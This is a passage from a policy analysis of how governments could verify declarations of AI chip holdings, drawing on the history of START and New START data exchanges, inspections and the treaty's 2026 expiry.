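(950 ÷ 1,000) × (949 ÷ 999) × … × (891 ÷ 941) ≈ 0.042.

By opening only 6 percent of the racks, inspectors would therefore have about a 95.8 percent chance of finding at least one false rack, and on average they would find three. The result depends heavily on how many racks are false.

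| False racks out of 1,000 | Chance of finding at least one if inspectors check 60 | If they check 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 12% |
| 10 | 46% | 72% |
| 20 | 71% | 92% |
| 50 | 96% | 99.9% |

Ten false racks would hide 720 chips, enough for a useful cluster, and a single visit would miss all ten more often than not. Inspectors would have to check almost 260 racks to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A second visit also helps if the owner leaves the false racks in place. If there are 50 false racks, the chance that two separate checks of 60 racks both miss them falls to about 0.2 percent.

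Instead of taking all 3,600 chips from 50 racks, the owner might take three or four from every rack in the building and leave fakes in their place. Inspectors who only glanced at each rack would see nothing wrong. But if they checked one randomly chosen chip in each of 60 racks, each chip would have about a 5 percent chance of being fake, and the inspectors would still have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fake. Choosing individual chips at random therefore works almost equally well however the owner arranges the fakes.

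Checking one chip per rack also reduces false alarms. If honest delays leave 0.125 percent of the list out of date, as five-day reporting could, checking all 72 chips in each of 60 racks would find five or six errors per visit on average, while checking one chip per rack would find an error in about one visit out of 13.

These figures assume that the racks are chosen at random, that the owner learns which ones only after the freeze, and that no false chip passes the test. People are poor at choosing randomly and may avoid racks that are awkward to reach, so the two sides could roll dice in front of each other. Ten inspectors working in pairs, with each pair taking an hour per rack, would finish 60 racks in 12 hours, half the limit for most Type Two inspections.

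Inspectors would sample many more racks per visit than the one missile they checked under New START, because technicians open racks every day, while opening a silo and removing the front section of a missile is slow and hazardous. But sampling tests only the declared racks. Inspectors would have to walk through the building to look for undeclared ones, and no sample at a declared site can show that a state has no undeclared chips elsewhere.

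### Confirming what the chips compute

After a successful visit, the inspectors could be fairly sure that most of the 72,000 chips were present and working, but they would not know whether the chips were translating documents, simulating warheads or choosing targets.

Inspectors would need much more access to check the computing itself. In one approach that Baker and colleagues examine, the owner would keep records of the programs, data and models it used. A separate cluster that both sides trusted would rerun part of the work to check whether the results matched. Sensors at the data center would measure power use or other physical signs, so analysts could check whether the declared work accounted for all the computing the chips had done.

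Each step raises problems for an intelligence agency. It would have to put secret models and data into a cluster that its rival had helped to build, and accept foreign sensors in its data halls for months or years. Strong protection might keep the rival from reading the data, but the agency would be trusting that protection with its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues also listed several unsolved technical problems, including how to detect programs and data designed to fool the rerun, and how to prove from network traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work.

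Interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers seem closer to ready, because neither needs new technology. But the results depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Staff with security clearances have usually promised to keep their work secret and may go to prison for discussing it. An agreement could exempt them from punishment for reporting a violation, but they would have to trust their own government to honor it.

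## How would undeclared holdings be found?

Inspectors at a declared data center can check whether the owner told the truth about that building, but they learn nothing about buildings the owner left off the list. The IAEA calls a declaration correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it covers everything the state had to declare. A ministry with 60,000 chips could declare 40,000 of them, pass every inspection, and still have an incomplete declaration. Similarly, before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors accounted for the nuclear material Iraq had declared while Iraq secretly worked on a bomb.

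According to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), the IAEA looks for omissions by comparing a state's reports with inspection results and with outside information such as news, trade data and scientific papers. Krawec thinks researchers could soon build a public database of such information about AI, because they would not need anyone's permission. Krawec expects a compulsory inventory of AI hardware to be much harder, since no international body has the power to demand one. Two governments could exchange inventories without such a body, as the United States and Russia did, but each would still need its own ways of finding what the other had left out.

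### How START looked for hidden missiles

START's negotiators worried most about missiles on trucks and trains, which the Soviet Union could hide and later load onto launchers. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that the United States did not know how many of these missiles the Soviet Union had built before the treaty.

Each side searched mostly by satellite, and START made this easier in several ways besides banning interference and concealment. Under the treaty text published by the U.S. State Department, truck-mounted launchers had to be based within declared areas of at most five square kilometers, each with no more than ten launchers and no more shelters than those launchers needed. A launcher based anywhere else was a violation, so analysts could prove cheating without counting the whole force. Seven times a year, each side could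 ask the other to display the launchers or bombers at a chosen base in the open. The display had to start within 12 hours of the request and continue until 18 hours after it, which left at least six hours for satellites to take pictures.

START also allowed "suspect-site" inspections, but only to confirm that a plant was not secretly assembling mobile missiles or their first stages. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, inspectors could visit only facilities on an agreed list, and each visit counted toward the same limit of 15 as inspections to check updated data. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that the list named three sites for each side. Any plant that made missiles at least as large as the smallest mobile ICBM was subject to inspection, because it could have switched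 to making mobile missiles. Neither side could use these inspections to check a suspicious building that was not on the list.

START's most direct check on completeness was to count mobile missiles as they left the factory. Before the treaty, the United States estimated Soviet missile production from satellite images, but satellites could not watch a plant all the time, and analysts had trouble telling which vehicles leaving it carried missiles. START therefore let American monitors live beside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk. A fence surrounded the plant, and every vehicle large enough to carry a missile's first stage had to leave through one gate, where the monitors had scales and measuring equipment. The United States had no mobile missiles in service, but it agreed to treat its Peacekeeper missile as mobile so that Soviet monitors could watch an American plant in return.

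None of this could rule out a hidden force. The Congressional Research Service says a determined Soviet effort to build and hide some extra missiles could have succeeded, although START would have made it more complicated and riskier. Discovery would have been most likely if the Soviet Union tried to mix the hidden missiles with declared ones, for example to repair them or train crews.

### What New START dropped

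New START ended the monitoring at Votkinsk, the list of suspect sites, the open displays and the limits on the size of mobile-missile bases. It relied instead on the 48-hour notice before a missile left its plant and on identifiers for every missile.

Monitoring at Votkinsk had become one-sided. Russian monitors left the American plant at Magna, Utah, in 2001, when inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The United States had stopped making new long-range missiles, while Russia had built dozens since START monitoring began, The Washington Times (2009) reported. A source close to the talks told RIA Novosti (2009) that Moscow wanted to end the monitoring because its own inspectors had not watched similar American plants since 2001. The Bush administration agreed to end it, and Russia rejected later American attempts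 to restore it. The last American monitors left Votkinsk in December 2009.

Critics thought the United States had given up too much. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010) argued that "Data exchanges do not verify anything", since a cheater would not send a notice about a missile it meant to hide. It also pointed to the SS-16, a mobile missile that American officials suspected the Soviet Union of deploying secretly. American satellites and other sensors could not settle the question. Under START, Russia had kept some mobile launchers outside their declared areas for long periods. That case also counts in START's favor, because the United States noticed the launchers and Russia eventually let inspectors visit them.

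Defenders replied that New START did not need so many checks. The Union of Concerned Scientists judged that the notices, satellites, identifiers and inspections together would reveal any militarily significant violation. By then the United States had been counting Russian missiles for 15 years, and any that Russia had hidden before START were old and probably poorly maintained. The Congressional Research Service also notes that Russia was adding only six or seven missiles a year, compared with dozens a year in the 1980s.

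The critics were right that a notice from the owner is weaker evidence than an independent count, but the defenders had the better argument about the size of the risk. At that rate of production, Russia would have gained about 16 missiles if it had hidden a quarter of its new ones throughout New START's original ten years. The treaty's limit was 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

A compute declaration would have neither of these advantages at first. No government has spent 15 years independently counting another's AI chips, and the chips are produced in very large numbers. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The parties would therefore need something more like START's count at Votkinsk than New START's notices.

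### Counting chips where they are made

Advanced AI chips pass through very few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes the processors and dominates the advanced packaging that joins them to their memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, which comes in stacks of thin chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a plant for leading AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex.

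Monitors at a packaging plant could count chips at the final test, where a machine checks each one before sale. Monitoring the gate, as at Votkinsk, would work poorly because a worker could carry a valuable chip out in a pocket. The monitors could compare their count with the materials that went in. A B200, for example, uses eight stacks of memory, so a plant that made only B200s and received 8 million stacks could finish at most 1 million chips. If it reported 900,000, its owner would have to explain what happened to the other 800,000 stacks. Some would have failed during packaging, so the monitors would also need to know the plant's normal failure rate.

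Outsiders already do a rough version of this calculation. Epoch AI uses TSMC's revenue to estimate how many silicon wafers the company has processed. It estimates packaging from reported factory capacity and memory from company statements. It then allows for unsold stock and for the months between making a part and selling the finished chip. These estimates depend on companies that publish detailed accounts, so they would be least helpful for a plant that a government wanted to keep secret.

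China is the hardest case because it is building a separate supply chain. Memory is now the main limit on Huawei's output, so records of memory sales help check how many AI chips Huawei could have made. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese factories produce more. Foreign companies' records would then cover a smaller share of Chinese chips, and the United States would need access to Chinese plants. China would presumably ask for the same access to TSMC's plant in Arizona. This exchange might last longer than the one at Votkinsk, since both sides would still be making chips that the other wanted to count.

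### How well can outsiders count chips today?

The best public estimates cover sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* combines company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. In most of its 90 percent ranges, the upper end is about twice the lower end. Epoch is most confident about Nvidia, which has disclosed how many of its main chips it shipped, and least confident about Amazon's own chips. The data leave out smaller makers and still count retired chips.

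Epoch AI counts in H100-equivalents, which are almost the same as standard chips, except that Epoch compares speeds at 8-bit rather than 16-bit arithmetic. Koopmanschap and Barten describe their world total of 20.2 million as chips, but it is probably in H100-equivalents too.

Working out which country has the chips adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI's ownership data attribute less than 6 percent of the world total to Chinese owners. Its newer estimate, based on customs records and Chinese production, places about 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 in China and 72 percent in the United States. The first figure measures ownership and the second measures location, which can differ because a company can own chips in another country. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* explains that the ownership figure also omits smuggled chips.

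Chip smuggling is probably too large to ignore. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000. The gap between the low and high estimates is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which is more than many governments could buy. At the high end, most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled.

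None of these estimates gives a separate figure for China's armed forces. Epoch AI (2026) assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a single group. An American official could use the public data to judge whether a Chinese military declaration was possible, but rarely whether it was complete.

### Finding the buildings

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data center needs a lot of cooling equipment, much of it outdoors. Koopmanschap and Barten use this to estimate how small a data center must be to avoid detection by satellite.

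| Size of site | Power | What a satellite could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers beside a fairly small building |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container |

The largest of these sites stands out because it has more cooling equipment than most buildings its size. A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. In a test, a program for detecting data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below 10 megawatts. The test was small, and intelligence agencies with better images may be able to find smaller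 sites.

Electricity records have similar limits. A data center uses power steadily day and night, while most offices use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories also run around the clock. The rival government would also need the power company's cooperation to see the records. An earlier study estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts. It put the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000, which is too many for inspectors to visit.

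Outsiders can also estimate how much computing a known site does. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images of cooling equipment, among other evidence, to estimate the size of a data center in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. That is roughly twice the power Koopmanschap and Barten assume for H100s, so a secret site with Huawei's present chips would be easier to spot than one with the same amount of Nvidia computing. More efficient chips would make a site harder to spot. A B200 does almost 60 percent more arithmetic per watt than an H100, so a site just under 10 megawatts could hold nearly 16,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000.

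Horinger is a commercial site, and Huawei has published information about it. A government that wanted to hide a data center could put it inside a steelworks or underground, or divide the chips among ten small buildings. Dividing them would slow the training of one large model but would matter much less for running many copies of a finished one. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that they can't rule out even a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Epoch AI has located buildings that hold about 15 percent of the world's leading AI chips. It was looking only for large sites, so a determined search would find more.

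START's rules could help with some of this. Governments could promise not to disguise cooling equipment or run it underground without declaring the site. They could also adapt START's open displays. If one side suspected that a supposedly empty hall was full of working chips, it could ask the other to cut the hall's power for six hours while satellites with heat sensors monitored it. A list of suspect sites could include packaging plants, server factories and large data centers with no declared military use. The hardest case would still be a ministry that secretly rented part of an ordinary commercial data center, because satellite images don't show who a building's customers are.

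### Chips sold before the agreement

When an agreement begins, each side already has chips that nobody has tracked from the factory. A mistake in this starting count, which accountants call the opening balance, carries through every later total. START had the same problem with mobile missiles. The count at the Votkinsk factory covered only new missiles, and American doubts about the older ones faded mainly because they aged.

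The oldest chip sales are often the hardest to trace. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives its widest error ranges for A100s and similar chips from before the American export controls of October 2022. Nvidia sold the A100 worldwide, so analysts have to guess how many went to China. It later designed versions for the Chinese market, which are easier to count because they had only one destination.

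Governments could also deliberately make the problem worse. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban on advanced AI development might stockpile chips before it took effect. A requirement only to declare chips would give them less reason to stockpile than a ban would, but negotiations can last for years, and a ministry might buy early in case limits followed.

Delay would leave more computing power to account for, even if no one hoarded chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months. If that continued, the total stock would double at about the same rate, and an agreement that started three years late would have an opening balance about 16 times as large. Governments could start collecting chipmakers' sales records now, before they agree on anything else. The IAEA did similar work in South Africa in the early 1990s, when it used old plant records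 to check how much bomb material the country had made before inspectors arrived.

### A worked account

The simplest way to look for missing chips is to subtract everything with a known explanation from everything the factories made:

unexplained = produced − exported − retired − declared.

The IAEA uses a similar calculation for nuclear material. The table applies it to an invented state that imports no chips and covers the first few years of an agreement. All figures are in standard chips. The "declared" line includes 60,000 government chips and 520,000 that companies have reported.

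| Invented account | Best estimate | Error with company records | Error with monitors in factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced | 1,000,000 | ±50,000 | ±5,000 |
| Exported | 300,000 | ±15,000 | ±1,500 |
| Retired | 100,000 | ±20,000 | ±2,000 |
| Declared | 580,000 | ±3,000 | ±3,000 |
| Unexplained | 20,000 | ±56,000 | ±6,300 |

Independent errors partly cancel, so the error in the last line is smaller than their sum. For company records it is

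√(50,000² + 15,000² + 20,000² + 3,000²) ≈ 56,000.

With company records, the number of unexplained chips could therefore be anywhere from zero to 76,000. The state might be honest, or it might be hiding more chips than its government declared. Ten thousand H100s could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in less than two weeks, so an error this large could hide several militarily useful clusters. With monitors in the factories, the range narrows to between 13,700 and 26,300. The rival could then be fairly confident that chips were missing and would have good reason to demand an explanation.

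The same percentage error can hide more chips as production grows. A 5 percent error in the production figure alone is enough to hide 10,000 chips once a state has made 200,000. With a 0.5 percent error, the state would have to make 2 million chips to hide that many. The outside estimates available today are much less precise. A typical range from Epoch AI would put production in this example between about 700,000 and 1.4 million chips.

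These errors are also independent only if nobody manipulates the figures. A state that controlled the records could understate production and overstate exports and retirements, each by an amount too small to look suspicious. With company records, the four errors could then add up to 88,000 chips. This is a strong reason to get export figures from the buyers' countries and to keep retired chips until inspectors can watch them being destroyed.

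The account would not work if companies reported nothing. The 520,000 civilian chips would then be added to the last line, raising it to 540,000, and a secret military stock would be a small part of that total. Even an agreement that requires declarations only of military compute would therefore need some count of civilian chips to test whether those declarations are complete.

Chips made before the agreement leave another gap. Suppose outsiders estimate that the state began with about 200,000 older chips, but possibly as few as 140,000 or as many as 280,000, and the state declares 180,000. The declaration is plausible, but the state could be hiding as many as 100,000 chips. Factory monitors could not reduce that number, because they would count only new chips. The rival would need sales and shipping records from before the agreement, or would have to search for the chips.

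## How did the New START data exchange stop?

The exchange broke down in stages. Inspections stopped in March 2020, the treaty's commission last met in October 2021, and Russia sent its last full set of data in September 2022. By June 2023 both governments were withholding data and routine notices, though each said it would keep to the treaty's weapons limits. The treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

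### From the pandemic to the suspension

The United States and Russia agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. Exchanging data and notices required no travel, so it continued. In February 2021 the two sides extended the treaty for five years. A year later Russia invaded Ukraine. The United States broke off separate nuclear stability talks with Russia, but both sides kept exchanging treaty data through the first six months of the war.

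Inspections did not restart. According to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, the United States decided in June 2022 not to renew the pause in inspections, and on 8 August it told Russia it intended to send a team. Within a day, Russia had exempted all its facilities from inspection under a clause for exceptional circumstances, though it said it remained "fully committed" to the treaty.

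The Bilateral Consultative Commission was due to meet in Egypt that November. Russia called off the session four days beforehand, blaming the United States for the state of relations. Russia first described this as a postponement and then refused to set a new date, the Arms Control Association reported.

On 31 January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia had violated its New START obligations to admit inspectors and to hold a commission session within 45 days of the date first proposed. A department spokesperson said Russia could correct both violations by letting inspectors in and attending a meeting. Russia rejected the finding on 8 February and declared its "unwavering commitment" to the treaty. It also ruled out concessions on the American complaints until Washington gave up what Russia called a hostile policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends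 New START*.

Thirteen days later, on 21 February, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty but not withdrawing. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that he made Russia's return conditional on the United States ending its support for Ukraine and on France and the United Kingdom joining arms control talks. Russia gave formal notice on 28 February and stopped sending treaty notifications the same day.

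### How the United States responded

The United States proposed an emergency session of the commission in March 2023, and Russia promptly refused. The next six-monthly data were due on 30 March. After confirming that Russia would not send its figures, the United States withheld its own.

In mid-May the United States published its three totals for 1 March anyway: 662 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,419 deployed warheads, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. These totals were a small part of the data it would normally have sent to Russia.

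The United States kept sending routine notices for three months after Russia stopped. It ended them on 1 June, as the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) explains. The same day it revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrew, withdrew the standing clearances for their aircraft, and said it would no longer provide telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. The treaty had called for each side to share telemetry from an equal number of launches, up to five a year.

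| Measure | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Refused from August 2022 | Offered to host them until 1 June 2023, then revoked visas |
| Commission meetings | Refused from November 2022 | Proposed an emergency session in March 2023 |
| Six-monthly data | Sent the last set in September 2022 | Sent the last set in September 2022 and withheld the next on 30 March 2023 |
| Notices of movements and changes | Stopped on 28 February 2023 | Stopped on 1 June 2023 |
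| Telemetry | Refused to discuss an exchange | Withheld from 1 June 2023 |
| Missile launch notices | Said they would continue | Continued |
| Limits on weapons | Said it would observe them | Said it was observing them |

The launch notices continued because they were covered by a separate 1988 agreement. Unlike most of New START's notices, they are meant to keep the other side from mistaking a test missile on its warning screens for an attack. Both governments wanted that protection whether or not they trusted each other's figures. The United States also kept giving notice of major nuclear exercises under a 1989 agreement.

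### Could Russia legally suspend the treaty?

New START had a withdrawal clause but no suspension clause. Under Article XIV, a party could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events connected with the treaty's subject had jeopardized its supreme interests. It had to describe those events in a written notice, and the treaty would end three months after the other side received it.

Russia therefore turned to the general law of treaties. Its Foreign Ministry accused the United States of a "material breach" and said there had been a "fundamental change of circumstances" since the signing. Both terms come from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Russia is a party to the convention, and the United States, which has never ratified it, accepts much of it as customary law.

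The convention lets one party to a two-party treaty suspend all or part of it if the other party violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Russia claimed two such violations. It said the disputed submarine tubes and bombers put the United States over its limit, and it repeated its complaint that travel restrictions kept its inspectors at home.

The United States denied both. Its reply, the U.S. State Department's *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023), concluded that the suspension was invalid and that Russia remained bound by all its obligations. On travel, the United States added that Russia had not announced a plan to send a team since 25 February 2020 and so had never tested the alleged obstacle.

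The complaint about conversions had more substance, but Russia raised it as a ground for suspension very late. It had publicly disputed the conversions since 2018 but still agreed to the five-year extension in 2021. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that knows of a breach and expressly agrees to keep the treaty in operation can't later suspend it over that breach. Russian lawyers could answer that extending a treaty does not excuse a continuing violation. Even so, the extension badly weakens the claim that the conversions justified stopping everything in 2023.

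Russia's argument from changed circumstances was weaker still. The Foreign Ministry said the United States was seeking Russia's "strategic defeat", contrary to the principles in the treaty's preamble. The convention accepts a change of circumstances only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent and the change radically transforms the duties they still have to perform. The war had made relations far worse, but Russia still had the same duties to count its weapons, report on them and admit inspectors. Bugos reports that the Biden administration also argued that the war did not excuse Russia from these duties.

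Neither a court nor the commission ever ruled on any of this, but the choice between suspension and withdrawal had practical effects. Withdrawal would have taken three months and freed both countries' forces from the limits, while suspension took a week and left the limits in place. An analysis in Lawfare argues that Russia preserved the legal relationship so that it could offer a return to compliance in exchange for changes in American policy on Ukraine. Putin's two conditions support that reading, since neither concerned submarine tubes or visas.

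The United States did not accept the suspension as valid, so it could not simply stop performing its own duties. It described its response as a set of countermeasures. In international law, a countermeasure is an act that would normally be a breach but is lawful because it answers another state's breach, provided that it is proportionate and aims to bring that state back into compliance. The United States told Russia of each step in advance and offered to reverse them all. From June 2023, though, the flow of treaty data was the same as if both sides had suspended.

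### What Washington could still judge

Russia's last declared total was 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Two more warheads on existing missiles would put Russia over, and American analysts were unlikely to see the change in satellite images.

The State Department judged in its report on 2022 that Russia was probably under the limit at the end of that year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It said any excess in earlier months was not militarily significant. Russia was still sending data for most of that period, so the doubt came largely from the missing inspections. In December 2023, the Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* predicted that each side would grow less confident about the other's warhead count without notices and inspections.

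The U.S. State Department expressed more concern in its report on 2024, which went to Congress in January 2025. It had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty limits. But it thought Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. It called this a serious compliance concern, but found that Russia's violations did not threaten American national security.

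The finding does not show that Russia cheated, because a side that stays just below a limit can cross it through ordinary maintenance. Suppose Russia had 1,549 deployed warheads when a submarine returned from a long repair and took on 16 missiles with four warheads each, and Russia did not unload a similar submarine until a month later. For that month it would have had 1,613 deployed warheads, 63 over the limit. If the exchange had been working, Russia would have had to report each change in a missile's status within five days, and American analysts could have tracked the total. Without it, they had to estimate changes in the warhead count from the movements of submarines and missiles.

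The department had also stopped receiving Russia's twice-yearly counts of its warheads on land-based missiles, on submarines, and at each base. The 2024 report listed the six Minuteman missiles and eight Trident first stages that the United States had eliminated that year, but it gave no figures for Russian reductions.

American officials raised their concern with Russia several times. In December 2024 Russia repeated that it would respect the limits and declined to discuss the matter further. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the finding of a possible excess came from satellites and other remote sensors, and treats it as a sign of how capable they are. The sensors could rule out a large breakout and raise a suspicion of a small one, but they could not confirm or dispel it.

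### Putin's offer and the expiry

The treaty allowed only one extension, so it would expire on 5 February 2026 unless the two governments made a new agreement. On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for one more year if the United States did the same and did nothing to upset the balance of deterrence. The offer did not include inspections or data exchanges.

Donald Trump said in October that the proposal sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. In an interview published on 8 January, he said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires", and promised a better agreement. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) describes a last attempt during talks in Abu Dhabi, where officials reportedly discussed keeping the limits informally for six months while negotiations resumed. Putin's spokesman confirmed the discussion,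 but American officials did not. The treaty expired on schedule, and Trump called that day for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty".

Six days later Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did. The United States made no matching promise. That month Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, said he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement" to keep the limits, according to Antiwar.com's *State Department Official*.

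The expiry also ended New START's ban on interfering with the other side's satellites and other sensors. The Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026) records that some experts had pointed this out beforehand. Since 2023, the United States had relied only on its own satellites and other sensors to monitor Russian forces.

### Was the treaty worth keeping?

American critics of New START objected mostly to the weapons it left out. The day after the treaty expired, Thomas DiNanno, the undersecretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that Russia's larger stock of tactical nuclear weapons put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". The treaty did not limit these shorter-range weapons, and it did not cover some of Russia's newer long-range systems, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone.

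China was never a party to New START, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) cites a Pentagon assessment that China may have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that Moscow had violated the treaty while the United States remained constrained by it. Mast (2026) told the secretary of state in January that the treaty no longer advanced meaningful arms control.

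Some critics also wanted the freedom to deploy more warheads. A bipartisan commission appointed by Congress had argued in 2023 that the United States should prepare to do so, because from about 2027 it might have to deter Russia and China at the same time. Loading extra warheads could take several years, and opponents of Putin's offer did not want to delay the start. They also feared that a one-year promise would turn into an annual one that later presidents would find hard to end.

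People who wanted to keep the limits also argued that another year of them would give Washington time to decide how to respond to China's buildup without having to worry about new Russian deployments, and that planning could continue in the meantime. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, warned senators that Russia might be able to load warheads faster than the United States if both abandoned the limits.

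The Federation of American Scientists has estimated how many warheads each side could add to the forces it already has.

| Force | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500, or 800 to 900 if every missile were full | 200 to 300 |
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds |

Fully loading missiles and bombers could nearly double both countries' deployed arsenals, though the Federation of American Scientists thinks this is very unlikely. Loading the bombers would take days or weeks. Submarines would take many months because each has to return to port for the work. Adding warheads to American land-based missiles would be slow and expensive, and refilling 50 empty silos would probably take years.

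The United States could also reopen its converted submarine tubes, as Russia had complained. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million for that work, to begin after 1 March 2026, less than a month after the treaty and its limits ended.

DiNanno and Mast described real gaps in the treaty, but letting it expire closed none of them. Ten months later, Russia's tactical weapons and China's arsenal still had no limits, and no treaty limited American and Russian strategic weapons either. The case for accepting Putin's offer for a single year was stronger than the case against it, because the slower kinds of loading would hardly have begun in that time and the United States could have prepared for them anyway.

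The critics had a stronger argument about verification. Putin was offering to observe limits without sharing data, and the State Department already could not confirm that Russia was observing one of them. Some experts proposed restarting inspections and data exchanges before February 2026 to give any informal limits an agreed starting point. This would have answered much of the critics' objection, but Russia had not offered to restart either.

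### Shenzhen and the state of talks

For most of 2026 the two governments were not negotiating. Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, said in June that Moscow had noticed American signals of interest in discussing strategic stability, possibly between the two countries alone. But he said there was no dialogue, and that a full one would require a change in American policy toward Russia, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков* (2026). Since at least 2023 he had objected to negotiating about nuclear weapons separately from other disputes, a practice called compartmentalization on which earlier agreements had largely depended.

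China made a similar link when it broke off nuclear talks with the United States after a single meeting in November 2023, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan.

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for the first three-way summit of their countries' leaders. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations. Putin said afterward that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it.

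China showed small signs of movement on arms control. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Xi did not repeat China's usual position that it would join arms control only after the United States and Russia had made deep cuts. However, Trump told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building, it asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, which he said would be hard for him.

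Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, called the result useful but "woefully insufficient". In the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he points out that the same three countries have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters with France and the United Kingdom since 2010, with no tangible results on arms control. He wants all five to freeze the size of their forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START.

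The day after the summit, Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect a formal dialogue on arms control, either with the United States alone or among the three. Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reported him as saying that the leaders' meeting might bring a detailed discussion closer, but that it would be rash to treat security as only a matter of nuclear weapons when new kinds of arms were appearing. In early December 2026 there were still no negotiations on a new treaty. The agreements on launch and exercise notices were separate from New START, so its expiry did not end them, but neither requires a government to declare how many weapons it has.

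## What does the breakdown show about how long a compute declaration would last?

START ran for 15 years, and New START ran for 12 before Russia suspended it, so the United States and Russia exchanged data for 27 years in all. One case isn't enough to predict how long an agreement on chips would last, but it does show which pressures the exchange withstood and which it didn't. A compute declaration would probably face similar pressures, and it would lose its value much faster once updates stopped.

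### Why did the exchange stop?

When Putin announced the suspension, he blamed American support for Ukraine and other Western hostility, according to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from NTI, a Washington group that works on nuclear risks. The dates fit this explanation, since Russia refused inspections six months after it invaded Ukraine and stopped its notices a year after. But Russia kept sending data through the first year of the war, so the war did not make the exchange impossible.

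The exchange had also survived earlier crises. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and the United States responded with sanctions, both sides kept inspecting at the maximum rate the treaty allowed, for a total of 252 inspections in New START's first seven years. In 2019 the treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed amid accusations of cheating, but New START inspections continued until the pandemic.

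The war that began in 2022 was far larger than the fighting of 2014, and the pandemic had already stopped inspections. Russia only had to refuse to restart them, whereas in 2014 it would have had to end inspections that were taking place regularly. The pandemic never interrupted the notices, which continued for six months after that refusal. A pause that both sides accept for good reasons can still be dangerous, because it makes a later refusal easier.

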